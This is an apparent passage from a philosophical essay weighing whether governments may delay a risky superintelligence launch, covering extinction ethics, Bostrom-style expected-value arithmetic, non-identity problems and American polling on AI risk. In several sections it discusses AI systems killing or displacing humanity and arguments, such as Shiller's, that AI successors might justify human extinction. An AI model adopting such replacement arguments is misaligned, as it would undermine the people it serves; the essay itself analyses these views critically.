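In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is more like a forest than like the Sphinx. Trees die, so anyone who wants to keep a forest has to replace them. If respect for humans never commits us to creating more of them, it allows extinction. The objection shows that Frick needs to distinguish the value of humanity from the value of individual humans, but he can accept the comparison, because a forester who replaces dead trees doesn't have to plant as many as the land will hold.

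Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state". To show that bare survival is not enough, he imagines a world in which each generation vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species continues, but its history, traditions and ties between parents and children are gone. His reasons against extinction might therefore also apply to a collapse or a loss of control from which people never recovered.

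The implications of Frick's view are less clear if AI systems replace human beings and go on doing science, making art and responding to moral reasons, since these are the capacities he says make humanity special. Finneron-Burns notes that Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, and that the philosopher Toby Ord would include in humanity any new moral agents we create. Derek Shiller argues that if artificial beings would live much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

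Finneron-Burns thinks humanity would have ended, because she takes humanity to consist of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. To explain why the bodies matter, she suggests Bernard Williams's idea that which species writes the symphonies may make no difference to the universe but does make a difference to us.

### What the living lose without successors

Samuel Scheffler argues from what matters to living people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that all human beings have become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, but nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks most people would still despair, and that much of what they do would come to seem pointless. Yet few people despair at the thought that everyone now alive will one day be dead. He concludes that the future existence of strangers matters more to us, in some respects, than our own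 survival.

Much ordinary work seems to fit this. The New Statesman (2020) gives examples of medical researchers and political activists, who know they may not live to see their goals achieved. People also value philosophy, literature, sport and religion partly as traditions that others began and others will carry on.

Scheffler's argument applies less directly to the gamble. A cancer researcher with 1,400 years ahead of her could expect to finish the work herself. If a launch killed everybody in an afternoon, nobody would be left to find life pointless, although people who expected it to fail could feel some of the same despair beforehand. The argument applies more directly to Parfit's thousand-year people, who would live for centuries knowing that nobody was coming after them.

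Scheffler gives living people a reason to refuse the gamble, one that Bostrom's calculation leaves out. If many people share it, far fewer people would accept a 50% risk than we would expect from the life-expectancy figures. But the reason concerns their own lives, so it doesn't identify a third party. If they have understood it and still agree to the launch, stopping them to keep their lives meaningful would be paternalism. An infant might later have the same complaint on her own account, but she was already a third party.

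### Evils that harm no one

That leaves Frick's kind of reason, on which extinction is bad although it is bad for nobody in particular. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, calls such evils free-floating. They wrong nobody in particular, unlike grievance evils, which somebody can complain of on her own behalf, as the victim of a theft can. He doubts that any example of a free-floating evil would convince everyone, but he suggests secretly mistreating a corpse and squashing beetles in the wild on a whim.

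Legal moralists would let the state forbid some evils of this kind. The judge Patrick Devlin defended their view in a 1958 lecture, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart opposed him. Feinberg sides with Hart. He agrees that criminal law has a moral purpose, but thinks that purpose is to protect people's rights, and nobody can demand protection from an evil that wrongs no one.

A restriction that rests only on the value of humanity needs the same kind of defence as legal moralism. It isn't paternalism, because it doesn't aim at the good of the people it restrains. It doesn't prevent harm to others either, because in the pure case, which sets aside infants and the dead, there are no others to harm. A government that stopped the launch for Frick's reason would be forbidding eight billion people to take a risk they all accept, for the sake of something that is not a person.

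### An exception for extinction

Feinberg's discussion leaves more room than his conclusion suggests for rejecting legal moralism in general but making an exception for extinction. He doubts that a harmless act can ever be evil enough to justify taking away the freedom to do it. But his examples are mostly private vices, taboos and acts of disrespect, where the evil is small and a ban would intrude on people's private lives. Extinction would end every human project at once and could never be undone, while a ban on launching a superintelligence would directly bind only a few companies.

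Feinberg also argues that retribution makes little sense without a victim, since there is nobody to whom the offender owes anything. This is a good objection to imprisoning people for harmless immorality, but a much weaker one to a licensing rule or a court order, which can prevent a launch without condemning anyone. Devlin claimed that a society may defend its shared morality as it defends itself against treason, because immorality could make it disintegrate. Feinberg thinks most modern readers will find this argument beyond saving, but it fits extinction better than it fitted sex, because a failed launch really could destroy society.

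The best reply is that the exception would justify too much. Suppose everybody joined Feinberg's pact to have no more children. If the value of humanity can override unanimous consent to a risky launch, it seems able to override unanimous consent to the pact too, which a government could do only by forcing people to have children. Few defenders of the exception would accept that. They can say that forced childbearing violates a person's body and a ban on launching doesn't. But then they concede that humanity's survival doesn't outweigh every claim of the living, and living people also have claims against a ban, since many of them will die of diseases that a successful launch might cure. Finneron-Burns herself is unsure whether the value of humanity could outweigh the suffering of the people who make it up.

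A government would also have to decide what it was preserving. If it took humanity to mean intelligent life, it might allow a launch that replaced human beings with flourishing machines, but if it considered human bodies essential, it would have to forbid the same launch. In the pure case, there would be no injured person whose complaint could settle the question, and officials would be enforcing one philosophical theory against everyone who disagreed with it.

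These objections are much stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. A ban could deprive everyone alive of a cure for ageing for the sake of a value that none of them put first. In Bostrom's 50% case with steady safety progress, the nine-year wait that is best for the average living person would also cut the danger to humanity by more than half. The old and the sick would still be worse off, and a strict follower of Mill would still refuse to override their consent. But someone willing to make one exception to the harm principle could reasonably make it here.

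## Count the losses on both sides of a restriction

Delaying an AI launch would harm people not yet born, as well as the old and the sick. Suppose a successful launch would end most disease. A girl born in the fourth year of a delay who dies of leukaemia at three would then lose centuries of life. She never agreed to the delay or to a launch, so a restriction also harms third parties.

A delay makes someone worse off if she would have been born anyway and dies of a disease AI could have cured. But a delay, like a launch, changes who is born. A woman who lives under a permanent ban in 2150 and dies at eighty of something AI could have cured would probably not have existed without the ban. Anyone who uses the non-identity problem to dismiss Joan's complaint about a rushed launch has to dismiss this woman's complaint too. Harman's non-comparative account gives Joan's complaint slightly more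 support, because the launch put her under AI control, whereas a ban only leaves a disease uncured.

### Ten trillion lives a second

The largest estimate of the loss from delay comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. Delay causes a loss because the stars are already burning and most of their energy goes unused. Bostrom counts about ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes that each could support ten billion people. Each second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives. The figure would be far higher if computers could run human minds.

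Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who want as much total well-being as possible should accept delay to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even though this argument seems to favor enormous haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that a catastrophe would destroy entirely. If the future would last a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1% of that future. By the same calculation, the expected gain from a ten-year delay that reduced the risk by eight percentage points would be about eight million times the loss.

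Bostrom gave a different answer for utilitarians with a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see the galaxies settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, a loss he considered roughly comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease. But there may be at least a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive long enough to share in that future, and their gain could be astronomical. These utilitarians therefore have to weigh the risk that people die of old age before then against the risk that they die in a catastrophe, whereas utilitarians without that view should always choose safety.

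Bostrom's person-affecting view officially counts people who will come to exist, but he explains in a note that it excludes them in practice because of what is now called the non-identity problem, except for fetuses and fertilised eggs. That exception is probably too narrow for the first few years after a decision, when many of the children conceived would have been born whatever was decided.

### A ten-year wait

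This example uses illustrative figures to show how far apart the two answers are. Suppose launching a superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and launching it in ten years carries a 2% risk. The yearly death rate is 1 in 40 before a successful launch and 1 in 1,400 after it, as in Bostrom's 2026 model.

These numbers are plausible. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, though the question was not about a launch today. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

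Launching now gives a living person a 90% chance of 1,400 years, or 1,260 expected years. If everyone waits, 22.1% of people die during the ten years, and the average person lives 8.8 years of that time. The other 77.9% then have a 98% chance of 1,400 years:

8.8 + 0.779 × 0.98 × 1,400 ≈ 1,077 years

So waiting costs the average living person about 183 years, and it costs eight billion people about 1.46 trillion life-years. In return, it adds eight percentage points to the chance that humanity has a future. If F is the number of years that people not yet born would live in that future, waiting breaks even when

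0.08 × F = 1.46 trillion

which makes F about 18 trillion life-years. That is eight billion people at a time for roughly 2,300 years, about as long as the time since Aristotle. If future people also lived for 1,400 years each, 13 billion of them would be enough.

This calculation counts a year of life for someone who may never exist as equal to a year for someone alive now. Many people would give it less weight. If it counts one tenth as much, the future has to last about 23,000 years for waiting to break even. If it counts for nothing, no future is long enough, and on these figures the population does better to launch at once.

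A longer future also justifies a longer wait, though each additional year reduces the risk by less. Suppose the risk falls by the same fraction every year. The first five years of waiting remove about 5.5 percentage points of risk, and they are worthwhile if future people get full weight and the future would last at least 1,400 years. The next five remove only 2.5 points and impose greater losses on the living, so they are worthwhile only if the future would last at least about 4,400 years. For another five, it would have to last about 10,000 years.

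### What the illustration leaves out

The comparison ignores the risk that something other than AI destroys humanity during the ten-year wait. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic had a 1% chance of doing so, and an early superintelligence would have prevented it, the break-even future would rise from 2,300 years to about 2,750.

The comparison also leaves out what the unborn lose from the delay. If waiting simply removed ten years from the start of a future with eight billion people, the unborn would lose about 80 billion life-years, roughly a twentieth of what the living lose. The comparison also treats every failed launch as extinction. After a loss of control, many people might still be born, and the loss would be how much worse their lives were.

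The death rate makes the biggest difference. A constant rate of 1 in 40 per year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies that more than a fifth of the population dies within a decade. In 2025 about 63 million people died, fewer than one in a hundred. If 8% of the living died during the wait, waiting would give the average person about 1,270 years, slightly more than launching now, so the case for delay would not depend on counting the unborn.

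Some people would still lose badly by waiting. A man of 85 with an even chance of living another ten years would drop from 1,260 expected years to about 690. On these figures, waiting is better for anyone whose chance of living that long is more than about 91%, which includes nearly every child. Assuming a constant death rate therefore makes delay look worse than real death rates would, and it hides that the main conflict is between the old and everyone younger, born or unborn.

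### How long the future might last

Could humanity expect to last another 2,300 years after a safe launch? David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works with a simple model that it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value comes afterwards. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these up for ever gives an expected future of

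(1 − r) / r centuries

For this to reach 23 centuries, r has to be 1/24 or less, a little over 4%.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected future | Ten-year wait pays at full weight? | At one tenth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 years | No | No |
| 4% | 2,400 years | Yes | No |
| 1% | 9,900 years | Yes | No |
| 0.4% | 24,900 years | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | 99,900 years | Yes | Yes |

This is awkward for people who think humanity faces many kinds of grave danger. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. If every century carried about that much risk, a safe AI launch would save only about four centuries on average, because something else would soon cause extinction. For humanity to last Bostrom's billion years, the risk would have to be around one in ten million per century.

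Thorstad also considers futures that improve over time. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times the present one, the total becomes (1 − r)/r². At 20% risk, that equals 20 present centuries, almost enough to justify the wait. If value grows with the square of time, the total is 180 present centuries, which is more than enough.

The other possibility is that the danger will pass. Thorstad uses the term "time of perils hypothesis" for the view that existential risk stays high for a few centuries and then drops permanently to a low level. Suppose r is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. The expected future is then about 640 centuries, and waiting is worthwhile even if the future is given one tenth weight. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks good support.

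A defender of the delay could answer that a superintelligence under human control might reduce the risk by preventing wars and pandemics. That would make the future long enough, but it would also make waiting more dangerous, since each year of delay would be another year without that protection. At a risk of 20% a century, a ten-year delay would carry a risk of about 2%, which would cut the gain from waiting from eight percentage points to just under six.

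### Whether high stakes create a duty

Waiting could make things go better overall without anyone being obliged to wait. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill try to derive obligations from better outcomes using what Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls the Stakes Principle. It holds that when enough value is at stake, rights and personal interests tend to matter little in comparison, so people ought to do what is best.

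Mogensen rejects the principle, starting from an example of Scanlon's. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think the staff ought to free him however many viewers it annoys. Yet a series of choices suggests that leaving him there would produce more good if the audience were large enough. In each choice, we can spare a few people some pain or spare many more people a slightly milder pain. Helping the larger group looks better every time, and the series ends with the football fans. If both judgments are right, the staff should free Jones even when leaving him there would produce more good.

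Nine hundred years of life is a substantial benefit, unlike an hour of football, and Mogensen's main argument concerns Hiroko rather than Jones. Hiroko is in much the same position as Parfit's Clare. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, but if she waits a year for an infection to clear, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen accepts that waiting would be better but doubts that she is obliged to.

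His reason is that two similar choices seem permissible. Hiroko could have the blind child if her only alternative were no child, and she could stay childless if her only alternative were a sighted child. Anyone who says she may not choose the blind child over the sighted one has to explain what makes that choice different, and Mogensen finds no explanation that works. Harman's explanation is that waiting offers similar benefits without the harm, but a doctor who can save only one of two patients is not obliged to pick the one who will recover without pain.

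Raising the stakes doesn't help either. If Hiroko may once conceive without waiting, she may presumably do so every time the choice comes up. Over enough repetitions, the difference in well-being can grow to any size.

Mogensen explains how so much value could fail to create a duty by borrowing Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that justify an act and reasons that require it. The chance to save a life at great risk to yourself can justify missing lunch with a friend, but it can't require you to give up an afternoon of video games. On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the good life a person would have is a reason that can justify creating her but never require it. One version of the view keeps the asymmetry by adding a duty not to create miserable lives.

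On this view, the prospect of billions of good lives could not by itself oblige developers to wait. It might still help to justify a government in making them wait, much as the prospect of a good life permits a couple to have another child even though their older children will get less attention and money. The comparison is a stretch, though, because the man of 85 loses much more than those children do, almost half of his expected years.

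Mogensen directs his argument mainly at attempts to raise the average well-being of later generations while the number of people stays about the same. Extinction would change that number. It would also kill living children, and hardly anyone doubts that developers can have obligations to them.

### Taking risks for people who may not exist

The illustration averages over outcomes, so it treats a 10% risk of extinction as five times as bad as a 2% risk. Many people are more cautious than that with their own lives, and the unborn can't say how cautious they would want others to be.

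The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that when you don't know someone's attitude to risk, you should by default choose for them using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave some pain in either case, but less than heat would cause in a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

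Whether this favours delay, as it seems to, depends on what the worst outcome is. Richard Pettigrew has used a similar principle to argue that utilitarians should prefer early human extinction, because the future might go terribly wrong if humanity survives. He offers this conclusion as a reason to distrust such reasoning, not as advice.

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) argues that the default gives little guidance when a choice affects who exists. To respect someone's attitude to risk, we have to ask how well she would fare in each possible outcome and weigh those results as she would. If she doesn't exist in an outcome, there is no fact about how well she fares in it. Some philosophers give her a welfare level of zero there, but Mogensen finds it incredible that a person who never exists has any level of welfare. If we consult only people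 who will exist whatever happens, the default becomes largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

He also tests a repaired rule, which first works out how well the members of each possible population would fare if that population existed, allowing for their caution, and then applies caution again to the uncertainty about which population will exist. His test case compares two gambles that differ only in that the second adds a man named Csaba in one of three equally likely outcomes. Csaba's life is worth living, and his existence leaves no one else worse off, yet the repaired rule scores the second gamble at 4.55 and the first at 6.67. With Csaba added, two of the outcomes contain the same people, so the rule groups them and in effect penalises the same uncertainty twice.

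Buchak's default can still guide choices for infants, who exist whether or not a launch succeeds. But extinction would prevent future people from ever existing, so there may be nobody whose attitude to risk we could respect. An argument for caution on their behalf has to rest on how bad it would be if they never existed.

### Whether AI successors would count

An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end everything a utilitarian values, but AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might go on to build their own civilisation across the galaxies. Some opponents of delaying AI argue that this possibility undermines the usual utilitarian case for delay. If those systems could feel, a utilitarian who cares equally about all sentient beings would have no basic reason to prefer human successors. These opponents conclude that most people who want a delay for the sake of the future really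 want to preserve the human species.

The argument allows for other utilitarian reasons to wait, such as the possibility that AI systems would feel nothing or would create great suffering. But its supporters say that few advocates of delay have given evidence for either, and that without evidence we should suspend judgement about whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours. Critics answer that the supporters have to show that such a civilisation would be valuable, because systems with aims very different from ours might care about nothing worth having.

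The illustration can cover both positions if we let s be the expected value of whatever follows a failed launch, as a share of the value of the human future it replaces. Waiting then saves only 1 − s of that value, so the break-even length becomes 2,300 ÷ (1 − s) years. That is about 4,600 years if s is a half and about 23,000 if s is nine tenths. Someone with no idea whether AI minds would flourish might choose a half and still favour waiting. The case for delay based on future generations disappears only if s is at least 1, which means expecting AI lives to be at least as valuable in total as the human lives they replace.

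Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attacks that expectation in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). If AI systems could get more pleasure from each watt than people do, and exist in far greater numbers, a utilitarian would have to give them nearly everything. They would resemble the "utility monster" of a thought experiment, which turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that, by utilitarian reasoning, it should get all of them. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have described a compromise in which such beings get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks thinks this still shows whom utilitarians would choose if they had to.

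He is more worried that people with this outlook work in AI companies. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about one in ten AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they believe AI systems will be morally better than people. He argues that even those who want humans to survive might accept some risk of extinction for greater total well-being.

That is a good reason not to let a small group decide for everyone, but it doesn't show that the lives of sentient machines would count for less. Hendrycks recommends replacing utilitarianism with Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected to that person. This gives people strong reason not to let machines replace them. But people alive now have few connections to anyone in the year 4000 either. If Eigenism gives distant descendants a tenth of the usual weight, the wait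 in the illustration again needs a future of 23,000 years to be worthwhile.

Happy machine successors make little difference under the harm principle. On most of the views about possible people, a machine that never exists because of a delay has no complaint, just as a child who is never conceived has none. Machines that do come to exist could suffer, and a launch that created millions of miserable ones would harm others as surely as it harms Sam. However well the successors lived, they could not waive the complaint of a child the launch had killed.

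### A pause that never ends

The illustration assumes that the launch goes ahead after the ten years. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) doubts this, arguing that AI progress depends on cheaper computing in the long run and on investment in the short run. Investment relies on momentum, and it would be hard to bring back once a pause had driven investors away. A pause would therefore probably lead to an AI winter, and humanity might never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than even a moderate existential risk.

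Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a stop would last extremely long. Grace compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. Grace argues that people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so good.

Bans can outlast their original purpose, and some people cite the long prohibitions on human cloning as a reason to fear this. But few people expect cloning to save their lives. A population that believed superintelligence could cure ageing would press hard for a restart, and investors would have good reason to return. This pressure makes Grace's view more plausible over a century, though the view is less comforting over the ten or twenty years that matter to old people.

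Even a modest chance that the pause became permanent could cancel its gain in safety, depending on how much a future without superintelligence is worth. If that future were worth nothing, an 8% chance would be enough, because 92% of 98% is about 90%, the same as launching now at a 10% risk. Hardly anyone thinks such a future would be worthless, since people have led good lives without superintelligence throughout history. If it were worth half as much as a future with superintelligence, it would take about a 17% chance to cancel the gain. If it were worth nine tenths as much, even a certain and permanent ban would be no worse for future people than launching now.

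The living have more to fear from the pause becoming permanent. In the illustration, each percentage point of risk that this happens lowers the average living person's life expectancy by about ten years. A delay that let companies keep building and selling weaker medical AI systems would preserve more of the investment and might save some of the people who would otherwise die during it.

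## Check what present people want for those not yet born

Many living people want humanity to continue and their descendants to be free, as well as longer lives for themselves. If most living people want future generations protected, a restriction on AI would give them something they want, so it would be odd to call it paternalism.

Suppose everyone in a village wants to leave the woods standing for their grandchildren, but each family cuts down a few trees because the neighbours do. A rule against cutting would carry out the villagers' own wishes. AI companies may be in a similar position. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

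A restriction of this kind depends on the wishes of living people, who may change their minds. If the villagers decide next year to sell the timber, the rule ends, but any claim the grandchildren had remains. So even if everyone polled supported a launch, that could not count as consent by the unborn, and if living people were indifferent to the unborn, that would not cancel any claims the unborn have.

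### Two experiments with a dollar

Joan was born under AI control after a rushed launch. She would not exist without the launch, and philosophers disagree about whether it harmed her. Voters' views on cases like hers matter in practice, because people may be unwilling to give up much for later generations if they care less about them after learning that a policy decides who will be born.

The philosophers Matthew Kopec and Justin Bruner tested this in a study published in 2022. They used the dictator game, a standard economics experiment in which one player receives money and decides how much to pass to another, who has no say. In their ordinary version, 177 people recruited online in the United States each had a dollar to divide.

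Another 176 people played an altered version with eleven possible recipients. Kopec and Bruner assigned each recipient in advance to one amount, from nothing to a dollar in ten-cent steps. A player who gave 10 cents gave it to the person assigned to 10 cents, and the ten others never learned that there had been a game. Like Joan, no recipient could have done better, because if the player had given more, the money would have gone to someone else.

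The average gift fell from about 24 cents in the ordinary game to under 16 cents in the altered one. The share of players who kept the whole dollar rose from 32% to 45%. Kopec and Bruner also asked players and recipients whether someone who gives nothing harms the other person. 45% said yes in the ordinary game, compared with 19% in the altered one.

Many of these people seem to have had comparative harm in mind. A recipient who gets nothing still has her participation fee and is in no distress, so calling her harmed makes sense only by comparison with what she might have received. But more than half saw no harm even in the ordinary game, and some still saw harm in the altered game, where that comparison isn't available. Kopec and Bruner concluded that the public is divided and may not share a single idea of harm.

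The game is a poor guide to what people would say about Joan, because nobody in it ends up in a bad state. Someone who shared Harman's non-comparative view would see no harm in either version. Kopec and Bruner added that the stakes were small, the results were immediate and the people who missed out really existed. They called their findings only suggestive. Still, they wondered whether publishing them was a morally bad idea, since learning about the non-identity problem might make people more selfish.

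Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, considered simpler explanations. The altered game has eleven possible recipients instead of one, and people often give less when more people are in need. An even split also no longer makes everyone equal, because ten people still get nothing. The researchers therefore added a third game, again with eleven possible recipients, in which a random draw picked the recipient after the player chose an amount, so the player's choice did not affect who received it.

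They recruited Americans online in 2022, had each play all three games in random order, and analysed the choices of 814. The average gift in each person's first game was about 29 cents and did not differ significantly between the versions. People who started with the identity game gave an estimated 2.7 cents more than those who started with the ordinary one (standard error 2.2 cents). These figures make even a two-cent drop unlikely, whereas Kopec and Bruner had found a drop of eight cents.

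Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota compared each person's three choices and found that people gave slightly less in the identity game than in the ordinary one, by 1.4 cents. But people also gave 1.1 cents less in the random game than in the ordinary one. The difference between the two drops was not significant, so the larger group of recipients probably explains most of the drop in the identity game.

Some people may still have cared about identity. The share of even splits fell by 6.9 percentage points in the identity game and by 4.4 in the random game, a statistically significant difference. About 12% of players gave less in the identity game than in the random one, but two-thirds gave the same amount in all three games.

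The two studies' results on giving conflict, and the later study deserves more weight because it had a larger sample and separated the recipients' identity from their number. It has no new figures on whether players thought low gifts did harm. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota suggest that group size could also explain the earlier answers on harm, but they didn't test this.

Kopec and Bruner also asked participants about a real non-identity case, in which using up natural resources leaves later generations poorer but also changes who is born. Most participants agreed that this harms future generations. After reading a summary of the non-identity problem, even more agreed that we can harm future people, which is some reassurance for Kopec and Bruner. This result should be read with some caution. According to the article's methods section, participants rated the claim that depletion does no harm, but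 the results section treats the same ratings as agreement that it does harm. Participants' answers also had no significant relationship to how they played the games.

These findings don't settle whether Joan was harmed, since the majority view may be mistaken and few participants had encountered Parfit's or Boonin's arguments. But the findings give politicians little reason to fear that voters will abandon future generations when they learn about the non-identity problem.

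### How bad people think extinction would be

Extinction leaves nobody in Joan's position. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment of Parfit's to find out how much people mind losing humanity's future. They described three outcomes:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

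Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as second, and extinction as worst were then asked whether the first two outcomes or the last two differed more in badness. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first two, since 80% is more than 20%. Participants who chose the last two find extinction uniquely bad, presumably because humanity would also lose its future.

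Other participants got different versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras, which the researchers expected to weaken people's feelings for the victims. In another, it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and a fourth said that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

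| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| A very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 students. The researchers think that people first focus on the deaths and neglect what comes later. That is plausible, but participants also learned from the reminder that survivors might recover and that humanity could then have a long future. This would have been new information for anyone who had assumed that losing 80% of the population would end civilisation anyway. Others may have taken the reminder as a hint about the expected answer.

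The sterility version is the most relevant to people who would never exist, because nobody dies in it. It resembles Parfit's thousand-year choice, except that people don't get the long lives. Nearly half the British participants found total sterility uniquely bad, twice as many as when a catastrophe killed people. The increase among Americans was smaller and just short of statistical significance.

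People can find extinction uniquely bad without thinking that the unborn have a complaint. A participant might agree with Frick that humanity is valuable for its own sake, or with Parfit that good lives are benefits. In a separate survey, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Answers averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. The same people agreed strongly that humanity should prevent extinction, with an average of 6.01. Many people therefore seem to want humanity to survive without being convinced that adding happy people makes the world better.

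Later work suggests that concern for future generations is part of the reason. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed small samples in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. About two-thirds or more of each sample said human extinction within a century would be bad. The three reasons Americans rated highest were the loss of human progress, the pain of those who die, and a failure in our duty to protect future generations.

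Yet people don't put this duty first when it competes with other things they want. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. People readily endorse protecting the future when a question doesn't mention what they would have to give up, which matters when interpreting polls about AI.

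### What Americans say about AI

Most of the recent polling is American. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September. AP-NORC is a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

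About eight in ten also told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A government that did so would protect people like Joan too, though the respondents may have been thinking only of their own lives.

How many people fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question asked. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. But when the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would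 go extinct because of AI. These results don't conflict, because people can worry about something they think is unlikely.

The fear has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name it. The magazine's headline for Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, goes too far. A mother who lists the cost of living and healthcare may care a great deal about AI but have no third choice. Jain argues more carefully that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Waiting for such effects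 would be a poor way to protect future generations, because by the time voters saw the effects of a failed launch, it might be too late to act.

Support for restricting AI is broad, but fewer people choose a halt when they can choose a slowdown instead. In a Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of over 1,300 likely voters backed a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI until guardrails were in place and to ban superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety was proven. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development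 but not stop it.

Safety rules get more support than a pause. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative it offered. The institute is an advocacy group, but its result agrees with Quinnipiac's.

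The population in these polls is therefore very different from the one in the pure case. Most Americans don't appear to accept the gamble, and the country where many of the leading companies are based seems to lack the solid majority consent that Häggström would require. A delay would still go against the wishes of the 8% who think AI is developing too slowly, but living people who have not accepted the risk are third parties too.

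### Risks in return for benefits

None of these results shows what chance of extinction people would accept for a cure for ageing, or how much of their own benefit they would give up for people not yet born. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that Americans hope for benefits from AI but also fear its risks, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call very serious. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that did pose a trade-off. Eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But the benefit in that question was national advantage, which may matter much less to a sick person than a cure.

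Coleman and colleagues came closer to asking for a threshold when they asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. These answers don't measure how much risk people would accept, since someone who puts healthcare ahead of preventing an existing 10% risk may still refuse to let a company create one.

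The answers also depend on what people are asked first. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Their median threshold for human extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. But they gave preventing extinction no more priority than the other half did when they compared it with issues such as education and homelessness. A single percentage from a survey would therefore be a weak basis for deciding how much risk a population accepts.

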